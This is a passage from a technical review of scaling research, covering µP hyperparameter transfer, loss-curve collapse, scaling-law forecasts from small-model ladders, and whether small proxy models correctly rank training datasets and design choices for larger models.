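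Training more seeds would not close the gap between narrow and wide networks. Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of several narrow networks that started from different random weights, which removes most of the variation caused by the starting weights. A single wide network still did better than the averaged group. In a simplified mathematical model, this happened because narrow networks had to learn more of the task through patterns that training picks up slowly. The trained CIFAR-5m networks showed the same tendency.

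The agreement also depended on µP, and networks with the usual settings drifted apart much sooner. Vyas and colleagues compare widths at a fixed length of training and make no claim about larger models that also train for longer.

### Loss curves with a common shape

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, took up that case. They trained three-layer transformers with 10 to 80 million parameters to predict either the pixels of small images or the moves in chess games. They also trained simpler seven-layer networks on an artificial task. Each model trained for t* tokens, their estimate of the best run length for its size. They then rescaled each loss curve L:

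ℓ(x) = (L(x t*) − L₀) / (L(t*) − L₀)

Here x is the fraction of the run completed, and L₀ is the estimated loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The rescaled curves for all model sizes matched almost exactly, which Qiu and colleagues call collapse.

Some algebra explains why. Suppose the loss of a model with p parameters after t tokens is

L = L₀ + t⁻ᵃ + p⁻ᵇ

with units chosen to hide the constants. Spending a fixed amount of compute in the best way keeps the last two terms in a constant ratio, r = b/a, at the end of every run. Substituting this into the rescaled curve gives

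ℓ(x) = (r x⁻ᵃ + 1) / (r + 1)

The result doesn't depend on the parameter count p. If r is 1 and a is 0.5, for example, every model's loss is 1.5 times as far above L₀ a quarter of the way through its run as at the end. The argument also holds, with a different r, if every model trains for the same multiple of its best run length. Models trained far beyond the Chinchilla amount could therefore share a curve too, provided they all exceed it by the same factor.

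With a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves differed between model sizes about as much as they differed between seeds at one size. When the learning rate fell to zero, they differed less between sizes than between seeds, in some cases for the whole second half of training. Some of this agreement comes from the rescaling, which divides each curve by its own final value. That forces all the curves to meet at 1 and cancels much of the random variation that lasts to the end of a run. Qiu and colleagues attribute the extra precision to this cancellation.

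The curves stopped collapsing when Qiu and colleagues scaled the settings badly. Replacing µP with one learning rate for every width separated the curves of the simpler networks, even at small sizes where the final losses were nearly identical. On chess, the best number of tokens grew as the parameter count to the power 1.02, and raising that exponent to 1.2 also separated the curves. Changing depth instead of width left a small shift that they could not explain.

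They describe the work as a small-scale proof of concept, but later papers have found the same pattern in other models. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), from the chip maker Cerebras, reports it in language models whose width, depth, batch size and other settings all change together. The pattern appeared only when the models had the same number of training tokens per parameter and optimizer settings suited to that number. The Llama 2 models, which differ in tokens per parameter, did not show it. *Abra* (2026) found the pattern in a family of six image generators.

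The two lines of research suggest different ways to match a companion's checkpoints with the target's. Suppose something happens in the 300-billion-parameter target from the earlier cost example after its first trillion tokens, 5% of the way through training. Vyas and colleagues compared networks after equal numbers of tokens, which would mean checking the companion after a trillion tokens too. The agreement they found between networks would probably have faded long before then. Qiu and colleagues compared networks after equal fractions of a run. A 1-billion-parameter companion with the target's ratio of tokens to parameters trains on 67 billion tokens, so the matching checkpoint comes after about 3.3 billion. The second method has better support for anything beyond the earliest stage, but that support comes only from loss curves.

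### Transferring estimates of uncertainty

Researchers have begun to test whether properties other than the loss also carry over from small networks to large ones. *σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues, 2026) studies how much uncertainty to assign to a network's predictions. It uses the Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution of plausible weights. A wider distribution makes the predictions less certain. A setting called the prior precision controls the width, and finding a good value for a large network can take a lot of compute.

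µP alone did not make the best value transfer. On a standard set of handwritten digits, it shifted by a factor of about 27 between widths 128 and 4,096, compared with about 3 under the usual settings. Bergna and colleagues then derived a correction that rescales the prior for each layer according to its width, and the shift fell to a factor of about 1.2.

They also trained eight-layer language models with widths from 128 to 2,048 on a billion tokens of web text. Using the narrowest model's precision for the widest one raised the test loss by an average of 0.0014 over ten tasks, compared with 0.013 under the usual settings. With a public pair of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the small model led to the same choice as the large one in seven of the ten tasks. A small model could also select which news articles people should label to train a larger one. In one test, the larger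 model's accuracy was only 0.0014 lower than when it was used to select the articles.

The main proof covers simple fully connected networks, not transformers, and the theory varies only width. Bergna and colleagues trained each language model with one seed and analysed finished models, so their results don't show whether uncertainty develops the same way during training. The results do show that a property can transfer once someone has worked out the right correction for it. A researcher studying honesty or deception in companion runs has no such correction.

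### What the width rules leave out

A companion differs from its target in more than width. *Tensor Programs V* found by experiment that settings often carry over to deeper models, larger batches and longer runs, but it has no theory for these cases. The best spread of initial weights did not transfer across depth. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) treats model size, batch size and run length separately, and shows that the best settings for a short run are not necessarily the best for a long one. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) combines µP with a batch size that grows with the square root of width. Under that rule, widening a model from 256 to 4,096 would quadruple the batch size.

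In a mixture-of-experts layer, each expert trains only on the tokens sent to it. If the model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, an average expert gets one thirty-second of the batch. Changing the number of experts therefore changes how much data each expert's weights learn from at every step, even when the width stays the same, and a rule for width alone cannot correct for that.

Even the explanation for µP's success with width is in dispute. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP*, point out that µP's rules rest on strong assumptions about how closely a layer's inputs line up with its weights and updates. They argue that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, may matter more than µP for transferring learning rates in practice. µP also doesn't always produce the better model. A blog post, *revisiting neural network parameterizations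 for optimal performance* (2026), reports that when the original results were re-run, the best model with the usual settings beat the best µP model at every width.

The developers of Marin, a project that builds language models in public, tried µP and concluded that it was "not worth it compared to our heuristic version" (*Selected Experiment Reports*). According to their report *621 MuP*, µP gave much higher losses than the usual settings at 150 million parameters. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model with four times the width, it reached about the same loss as their heuristic, but with some spikes along the way, so they saw little reason to complicate their system "for now".

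Marin's rule of thumb was to divide the learning rate by four when the width is four times as large. µP prescribes the same scaling for hidden and output layers under Adam, so Marin kept µP's main correction and dropped the rest. This seems sensible for a developer who mainly wants a low final loss, but it is less reassuring for companion runs, because Qiu and colleagues found that training histories can differ even when the final losses agree.

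A small model may also lack the capacity for something the large one learns. In a test with widths from 256 to 32,768, *Tensor Programs V* found that wider models matched or beat narrower ones at almost every point in training. A narrow model may therefore learn a skill later than a wide one, or not learn it before its run ends. Training it for longer won't necessarily help, since small models can get worse late in a very long run.

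One model can have a skill that another lacks even when their loss curves appear to coincide. If a skill affects one token in 10,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.0002, which is too small to see on an ordinary plot of a training run.

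## Forecasts: predicting a large run from a ladder of small ones

Developers forecast average loss better than any other property of a large run, although it can hide an individual skill. They train a scaling ladder of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the target's size. Some teams now preregister their forecasts, publishing the predicted loss before the large run finishes so that they can't adjust it afterwards. The small runs in a ladder are much like companion runs, so each forecast tests upward transfer for the property it predicts. So far, developers have mostly forecast final loss and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

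### Fitting the curve and extending it

The usual curve comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who introduced it with the Chinchilla model:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor that Qiu and colleagues call L₀. No model or dataset can get below it, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Fitting the curve means finding the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) that bring it closest to the losses on the ladder.

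Suppose, for example, that a developer trains three models at 20 tokens per parameter, each with four times as many parameters as the one before, and that α and β are equal. The number of tokens also quadruples from each model to the next, so the two penalties can be combined into one that shrinks by the same factor each time.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute, relative to the 1.6B run | Loss | Drop from the rung below |
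|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 2 billion | 1/256 | 3.15 | – |
| 400M | 8 billion | 1/16 | 2.70 | 0.45 |
| 1.6B | 32 billion | 1 | 2.40 | 0.30 |
| 6.4B | 128 billion | 16 | 2.20 (forecast) | 0.20 |
| 25.6B | 512 billion | 256 | 2.07 (forecast) | 0.13 |

The second drop is two thirds of the first. If each later drop is also two thirds of the one before it, the next two are 0.20 and 0.13, and the 25.6-billion-parameter model should finish at about 2.07. The infinite series of drops after the third model adds up to 0.60, so the floor E is 1.80. Solving 4ᵅ = 1.5 gives an exponent α of about 0.29.

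Without the floor, the developer would assume that the loss itself falls by a constant factor at each rung. The last two runs give a factor of 2.40/2.70, or 0.89, which would put the largest model's loss at 1.90, about 8% too low.

Small errors also grow when extrapolated to larger models. If the 400-million-parameter run had finished at 2.69 instead of 2.70, the drops would have been 0.46 and 0.29, and the forecast for the largest model would have been 2.10. An error of 0.4% in one small run leads to an error of 1.7% in the forecast, so three runs are too few to rely on.

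Three runs at one ratio of tokens to parameters also can't separate the penalty for limited data from the penalty for limited model size. The 1.6-billion-parameter model's loss is 0.60 above the floor. Training it on ten times as many tokens would lower its loss to about 2.25 if half of that gap comes from limited data, but only to about 2.33 if a quarter does. Developers who train far beyond the Chinchilla amount need to know how much of the gap comes from limited data, so they have to vary the length of the runs in their ladders as well as the size of the models.

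The top rung is especially valuable because it is nearest to the target. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about further training of small models from the Marin project, lets readers remove the largest runs from a fit. Removing the top rung makes the forecasts for bigger models worse, and the fit fails when more rungs are removed.

### Seeds and checkpoints

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) tested how accurate such fits are in practice. They collected the losses of 485 published models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to them. For each family, they set the largest model aside and predicted its loss from the others. The best error they could typically get was about 4%, compared with an average error of 18% when they assumed that the largest model would be no better than the best of the smaller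 ones.

Choshen and colleagues do not expect forecast errors much below 4%, because changing only the random initial weights can change a model's loss by up to that much. That figure is the maximum across a mixed collection of models, and a well-controlled recipe may vary far less, but the variation is still a reason to repeat the small runs with different seeds. They found that one larger model is usually more informative about the target than one smaller model, but training several small models can be a better use of compute because they average out the variation between seeds.

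Fits that included intermediate checkpoints were also much more accurate than fits to final losses alone, as long as roughly the first 10% of each run was left out. This is a little surprising, since a checkpoint from the middle of a run has a higher loss than a finished run of the same length. Presumably the extra points reduce error from noise by more than this mismatch increases error. Saving dense checkpoints of companion runs to study how models develop during training therefore improves the loss forecast too.

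The same collection shows why a ladder should share the target's recipe. The fitted constants often differed greatly between model families. Choshen and colleagues borrowed the constants for model size from other work. They predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter one, but for OPT-175B, an older model from Meta, the errors were 37%, 25% and 15% when they started from models of 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

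### From loss to benchmark scores

Developers care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and OpenAI made a well-known early attempt to forecast GPT-4's capabilities. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used in the GPT-4 report (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and predicted performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs with about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted the logarithm of the share of attempts that passed, averaged over problems.

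OpenAI reported that the forecast was accurate, but it kept GPT-4's size and training data secret, so outsiders couldn't reproduce it. It also noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even while the average improved smoothly. A smooth average may therefore be a poor guide to how one particular ability will change.

Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published a much fuller test. Their targets were OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B, the larger of which trained on 5 trillion tokens. The ladder had 16 runs on the targets' data mix, combining four model sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters with four training lengths from one to ten times the Chinchilla amount. The whole ladder used 3.2% as much compute as the 7B run and 1.3% as much as the 13B run. By the 6ND rule, the 7B and 13B runs needed about 80 and 200 times the compute of the ladder's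 largest run.

The method has two steps. The first applies the loss curve to a "task loss", which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the length of the answer in bytes. The second converts the task loss into a score with an S-shaped curve:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − M)))

Here b is the score from guessing, b + a is the highest possible score, M is the loss at the midpoint and k sets how steep the curve is. A weak model scores about as well as guessing, and at first its score barely moves as its loss falls. The score then climbs quickly and levels off near b + a.

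The effect of an error in the first step depends on where the target lands on this curve. For a four-choice test with b = 25%, a = 75%, M = 0.8 and k = 10, the score at a loss of 1.2 is 26.3%, and forecasting the loss 3% too low raises the predicted score by only 0.6 points. At a loss of 0.8 the score is 62.5%, and the same error raises the prediction by 4.5 points. If every model on the ladder is still in the flat part of the curve, the fit has little information about where the steep part begins.

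Bhagia and colleagues fitted the second step to about 1,400 checkpoints, after smoothing them and dropping the first 10% of each run. For each question, they counted the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. The more familiar format, in which a model picks a letter, would have been useless for the ladder because models can't answer that way until they have several billion parameters. The table gives the errors as percentages of the true value.

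| Benchmark | Subject | Task loss error, 7B / 13B | Score error, 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 1.3 / 0.2 | 1.3 / 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | likely continuations | 0.3 / 1.2 | 1.4 / 2.5 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 2.0 / 2.7 | 1.0 / 1.1 |
| Social IQa | social situations | 4.3 / 3.6 | 2.0 / 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | general common sense | 11.7 / 18.5 | 4.2 / 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 1.3 / 0.9 | 10.6 / 7.8 |
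| ARC-Easy | easier science questions | 13.3 / 16.0 | 9.4 / 11.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder science questions | 7.0 / 9.4 | 16.9 / 17.5 |

The forecasts missed the scores by about 4 points on average, which is good for a ladder that used so little compute. On the two ARC tests, the first step overestimated the loss, so the second underestimated the score. The OpenBookQA loss forecast was nearly perfect, but the score was still off by about a tenth, so most of that error must have come from the S-curve. On CommonsenseQA, the loss forecast was off but the score forecast was close, probably because the S-curve is fairly flat around the targets.

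A developer can partly tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of a small model. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error in the predicted score for the 7B target. Replacing task loss with the loss on ordinary web text cut the 7B model's ARC-Challenge error from 16.9% to 1.4%, but raised its HellaSwag error from 1.4% to 4.5%. That comparison used the targets' real scores, so it doesn't show that a developer would have chosen the better measure beforehand.

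### Predicting scores directly

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, think the two-step method is unnecessary and that its errors compound. They fit the score Q to the training compute C directly:

−log Q = A / Cᵅ

Scores on multiple-choice tests are first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. The formula itself produces an S-shaped curve. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, where Q is the score, a model that starts at 0.8% would rise to 9%, 30%, 55%, 74% and then 86%, with the largest gains in the middle.

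They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs at 20 tokens per parameter with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They report that the direct method also extrapolated better than a two-step fit to the same models.

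Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting scores in one step, and missed by more than 30 points on average. This conflicts less with Apple's result than it seems to, because they extrapolated much further, to models with far more tokens per parameter than any on their ladder, while Apple's main test kept that ratio fixed. A one-step forecast may work well when the extrapolation is short and the formula is suitable, but fail badly when the extrapolation is long.

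Even when extrapolating a short distance, it is somewhat uncertain which formula is best. Krajewski and colleagues compared their formula with a more flexible curve that allows a bend. Their simpler formula had a slightly lower average error (2.0 points versus 2.5), but the flexible curve had the lower error on six of the twelve benchmarks.

They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because these scores were too noisy to help the fit. This is sensible for forecasting, but it means the method works only if some of the small models can do part of the task. If they all fail, it can't predict when a larger model will begin to succeed.

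### Marin's public forecasts

Marin's Delphi suite (2026) is the nearest public counterpart to a set of companion runs. Its developers trained models at a series of compute budgets starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, with several model sizes at each budget to find the best split between parameters and tokens. They then preregistered a forecast for a run with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, or about 10²³ operations. The Marin Community, which publishes the models, reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss after a 300-fold extrapolation in compute.

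This is far better than the 4% that Choshen and colleagues thought typical. The recipe probably explains some of the improvement, because it sets the learning rate by a rule that accounts for longer runs, whereas many older families were never designed for extrapolation. One very close forecast could also be partly luck. Readers can check this because the release includes the small runs, mid-training checkpoints, and larger runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations that the developers held out of the fit, with multiple seeds. The developers also published the code to rebuild the training data from public sources.

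Delphi was still built to forecast loss, which limits its models' use as companions. One has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. It is useful for finding the best way to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens, but it is a poor companion for a modern model trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter. The released models have also had no instruction tuning or safety training, so researchers can't use them to study how those stages change behaviour.

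The Delphi team forecast benchmark scores in two steps. They first predicted the probability a model would give to correct answers, then used an S-curve to convert that probability into a score. They could use the small runs for the first step because these probabilities improve smoothly even in small models. But models below about 10²¹ operations score close to chance, so the team fitted the S-curve to a pool of outside models instead. Those models had different data and recipes, so the score forecast lacks some of the control that makes the loss forecast convincing.

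Marin next tried mixture-of-experts models. It forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The actual loss was within 1% of the forecast, a margin of about 0.023 (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). A second model, with 67 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, also came within 1% of its target (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

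The project's largest run so far, with 535 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, had a public forecast based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast a lower bound on performance, because the developers meant to keep improving the model as it trained. The forecast is therefore a weaker test of the method than Delphi's, since a loss below it could come from either the improvements or a bad forecast. A loss above it would still count against the method.

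Dial records that this run finished on 5 November 2026, after two changes to the data mix and two extensions of the sequence length. Changes like these make losses hard to compare. For example, the 67-billion-parameter model trained on more code than the 129-billion-parameter one, and code is easier to predict, so the smaller model's lower loss does not mean it was better.

Dial also describes faults that the team found by running many small experiments before the launch. In about one run in ten, a numerical error made the output layer's weights collapse in size. A developer who tried the recipe once would most likely have missed it. Another fault appeared only in models trained far beyond the Chinchilla amount, where the loss blew up without a penalty to keep the output scores from growing. Developers can't predict either fault from the curve fitted to a ladder, because extrapolating it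 means assuming that the large run will go as smoothly as the small ones did.

### Whether predictable loss means predictable development

Together these cases are good evidence that average loss is predictable when the recipe stays fixed, but an accurate loss forecast can still miss particular behaviours. At a loss of 2, Delphi's 0.2% margin is 0.004, twenty times the 0.0002 by which the rare skill in the earlier example lowered the average loss. A forecast could therefore be as accurate as Delphi's even if the target unexpectedly had or lacked twenty such skills.

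The Ai2 ladder comes closer to a developmental result. Bhagia and colleagues found that models of different sizes tend to fall on the same S-curve relating task loss to score, both at intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training. A small model late in its run should therefore score about the same as a larger model earlier in its run if their task losses are equal. A developer could combine this curve with a forecast of the target's task loss during training to predict roughly when the target will reach a given score.

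Part of that agreement comes from the scoring method, though. A model gets a question right when the correct answer has a lower loss than the alternatives, so the score and the task loss must move together to some extent. The shared curve also describes a smoothed average over many questions and leaves out the first tenth of each run, when much of the early development happens. Two models with the same score may also reach their answers through different internal processes, which no fit to scores can detect.

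None of the four forecasts predicted when a behaviour would appear or how the model would acquire it. A skill that only some seeds learn would be even harder to predict, because the forecast would have to give a probability instead of a point in training. Delphi's files would allow a direct test of whether a skill's appearance can be predicted. A researcher could pick a skill that small models can learn, record when it appears in the runs below 10²¹ operations, publish a prediction for the runs at 10²² and 10²³, and only then examine their checkpoints. The repeated seeds would help show whether the prediction's error was larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same size.

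## Controlled comparisons: whether a choice that wins at small scale wins at large scale

Most companion experiments don't need a forecast as precise as Delphi's, because they compare two conditions. To find out whether a batch of bad documents does more harm early in training than late, a developer could train some companions with the batch near the start and others with it near the end. If the early group behaves worse, the developer mainly needs to know whether an early batch would also do more harm to the target, not how much more.

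The best evidence on how often an effect keeps its direction at larger scale comes from research that uses small proxy models to choose pretraining data. A few groups have checked those choices by training larger models on the losing datasets as well as the winning ones.

### Predicting the better of two datasets

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive open test in *DataDecide*. They prepared 25 training corpora, some of which differed only in how strictly a filter had removed low-quality pages. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on every corpus with three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla amount. They completed all three seeds at 1 billion parameters, but stopped the second and third runs early at smaller sizes to save compute. The project still took about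 820,000 GPU-hours, or $10 million at the hourly price used earlier.

Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of all pairs of corpora for which the small models pick the same winner as the large ones. Here is an invented example with four corpora:

| Corpus | Score at 150M parameters | Score at 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 52 |
| B | 38 | 50 |
| C | 39 | 49 |
| D | 35 | 45 |

Four corpora make six pairs. The small models' results rank five pairs correctly but wrongly put C above B, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

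Magnusson and colleagues ranked 25 corpora by the average score, on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, of the 1-billion-parameter models trained on them. The 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which corpus ranked higher in about 80% of the 300 pairs. Each small run used about 2% of the compute of a large one, by the 6ND rule. Intermediate checkpoints predicted the better corpus as well as finished smaller models that had used the same compute.

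They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results at several sizes and extending it to 1 billion parameters. None gave better decisions for the same compute than comparing corpora at a single size, even though a single-size comparison can't predict a crossover, where one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones. The fitted trends often crossed, but it was hard to tell real crossovers from noise. Extrapolation errors probably cancelled the advantage of fitting a curve. The Ai2 ladder's forecasts missed by about 4 points on average, and an error that large can easily misorder two corpora that differ by 2.

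The compute needed for useful predictions varied greatly between benchmarks. ARC-Easy took about 1/100,000 of the target run's compute, and HellaSwag took far more than ARC-Easy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing until the 1-billion-parameter target models were partway through training.

Measuring small models by the probability they gave to correct answers, instead of by their ordinary scores, sometimes improved the predictions. On two programming benchmarks, the small models' scores were too low to rank the corpora, but this probability predicted which of two corpora would produce the better large model for about 80% of pairs. It did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. On several tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, it was over 80% accurate with 0.01% of the target model's compute, which means a model of about 10 million parameters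 at a fixed number of tokens per parameter. Close to the target size, the ordinary score predicted better.

### How seed noise limits decision accuracy

Some wrong decisions come from luck with seeds. Suppose the true averages of two corpora differ by g points, and single runs vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ. If a researcher averages n seeds for each corpus, the chance of getting the order right is

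P = Φ(g / (σ√(2/n)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ equal to 1 point, this gives:

| True gap | 1 seed per corpus | 3 seeds | 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64% | 73% | 87% |
| 1 point | 76% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 points | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A benchmark is therefore easier to predict if its scores vary little between seeds or differ widely between corpora. In Magnusson and colleagues' 150-million-parameter models, MMLU scores varied little between seeds, and ARC-Easy scores differed widely between corpora.

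The large models' ranking is uncertain too. On most benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters reached 2 points for some corpora. With that much noise, averaging three seeds per corpus would correctly order two corpora with a true gap of 1 point only 73% of the time. Averaging ten benchmarks reduces the noise, but no prediction method could be expected to match the ranking perfectly.

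Training ten companions per condition would remove most of the noise at the small size, but it would not prevent crossovers, where the choice that wins at small scale loses at large scale. The test also covers only a small increase in model size. Its largest models are the same size as the companions in the earlier cost example, and the target model in that example is 300 times larger.

### When the training settings change the winner

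Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object to training models on every corpus with the same settings, as DataDecide did at each model size. A developer will normally tune the large run to suit the chosen dataset, so the goal should be to find the dataset that performs best when each is used with its own best settings.

The winner can depend on the learning rate. In one experiment, researchers trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models on either DCLM, a widely used web corpus, or a version of DCLM with stricter removal of repeated text, and repeated each run with three seeds. At the lower of two similar learning rates, the original corpus gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both.

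A simplified calculation for one training step shows how this can happen. The change in loss on held-out text is roughly

Δ ≈ −aη + bη²/2

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the step lines up with what would help on the held-out text, and b measures how strongly the loss curves upward along the step. Suppose corpus A has a = 3 and b = 40, while corpus B has a = 2 and b = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.028 and B by about 0.020. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.10 and B by 0.15, so the order reverses.

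Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate so low that the second term hardly matters, typically 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ instead of about 3 × 10⁻⁴. They prove that this preserves the ranking of datasets in a simplified type of wide network. They tested the method on language models with 23 datasets and more than 20,000 training runs, tuning the larger models separately for each dataset. With the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With learning rates well below 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model.

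These figures are closer to DataDecide's than they look. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%, and 0.92 to about 88%. So the usual practice did about as well as in DataDecide, and the remedy removed nearly half of the errors. Some of those errors were large. Picking only the top few datasets at the usual learning rate could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25, which is more than the loss fell in the ladder example from quadrupling both parameters and tokens from the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

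This remedy works for choosing a dataset but not for most companion runs, because a model trained at a hundredth of the normal learning rate changes too little to acquire skills the way the target model does. Wang and colleagues explain that its loss mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the held-out text. That loss can help rank two web corpora, but it is of little use for studying when a model learns arithmetic or whether a set of documents makes it deceptive.

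### Small models need more careful tuning

Poor tuning is a bigger danger in small models than in large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training). The share of random choices that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

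If a researcher tries only four random settings, the chance that at least one is this good is 28% (1 − 0.921⁴) for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. The margin of 0.1 bits per character is also generous, since at about four characters per token it equals a difference of 0.28 in the loss per token used in earlier sections. The result of a comparison between two small models can easily depend on which one happened to get the better settings.

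Trying too few settings can also hide a scaling law. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 settings at each size, the losses of models between 4 million and 34 million parameters showed no usable trend. With 64 settings the trend was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted larger models accurately. Choices that researchers often argue about, such as whether to count the embedding weights, mattered much less than the number of settings.

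They then tried their approach on the old question of where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the model's features to keep their size under control. The original transformer of 2017 applied them after adding each block's output to its input (post-norm), and later models moved them to before the block (pre-norm). The field needed nearly three years and a theoretical analysis to settle on pre-norm.

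Lourie and colleagues trained post-norm models with 511 settings at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million, and pre-norm models with 128 settings at each size. By their count, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. The experiment therefore took about as much compute as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters, and the 134-million-parameter runs used most of it.

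Pre-norm had a lower loss than post-norm over the sizes the researchers studied and was easier to tune at all of them. The extrapolation was less conclusive, because post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm beyond the tested sizes when they fitted a separate loss floor to each design, but not when they assumed a shared floor. They preferred pre-norm because the fits are most reliable near the data and because a design that is hard to tune is worse in practice. This is a sensible judgement, but they knew the accepted answer before they started, so the test is weaker than a preregistered one.

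Their method also assumes that the training data stay fixed. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when their losses are equal, but this no longer holds when the data change. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their advice to changes in the model. Their warning about tuning still matters for companion runs, but when an experiment adds or removes documents, a lower loss isn't enough to decide which choice is better.

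### Predicting abilities that small models lack

Some comparisons concern abilities that a small model barely has. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, give an example from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Larger models' scores rose steadily during training, but a 1-billion-parameter model's score fluctuated and tended to fall. Anyone relying on that score would have concluded that more training data made the model worse at mathematics.

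rBridge has a frontier model write out its reasoning for each problem, then computes the small model's loss on each token of that text. Each token's loss is weighted according to the frontier model's confidence in that token, which is meant to give steps in the argument more influence than formatting and incidental wording.

On DataDecide's 25 corpora, models with fewer than 100 million parameters reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% for a 1.2-billion-parameter target, averaged over ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Other measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to match this. Koh and colleagues excluded the hardest reasoning tests from this experiment because even the target's scores on them were too noisy.

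A second experiment compared a 1-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one after equal amounts of training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. A curve based on the small model's ordinary score explained an average of 30% of the variation in the large model's score across six reasoning benchmarks. Using rBridge instead raised this to 87% and cut the average prediction error from 3.7 points to 1.4. The unweighted loss on the same reasoning text did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from the text rather than the weights. Both models generally improve as training continues, which makes a close fit easier to achieve here than in a comparison between datasets.

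In the test most relevant to companion runs, rBridge used a curve from one dataset to predict the benchmark scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. It picked the better dataset on all five benchmarks, but always choosing the first dataset would have been right on four of them. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted score was 54% and the actual score was 45%.

In a companion run, rBridge could show whether a change in the data moves the small model towards good reasoning before the model can solve any problems. It is less suitable for finding when the ability appears, because the loss on a correct solution can fall gradually for a long time before the model can write one itself.

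### Whether the same data matter to small and large models

A companion experiment may remove one source or a few documents from the training data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, studied whether such changes affect small and large models similarly. They trained language models on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and several selections of web text, and compared losses on six test sets. The largest model had 760 million parameters, and each model trained on about the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data for its size.

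Datasets that gave the small models a low loss generally did the same for the large one, even when the small models had used 175 times less compute. (An appendix gives this gap as 85 times.) When the small models had used 370 times less compute, the correlation remained high on four of the test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which ask factual questions. On HellaSwag, the losses correlated well even for small models whose answers were no better than guesses. The agreement often held for individual HellaSwag questions, but less so for those in SQuAD.

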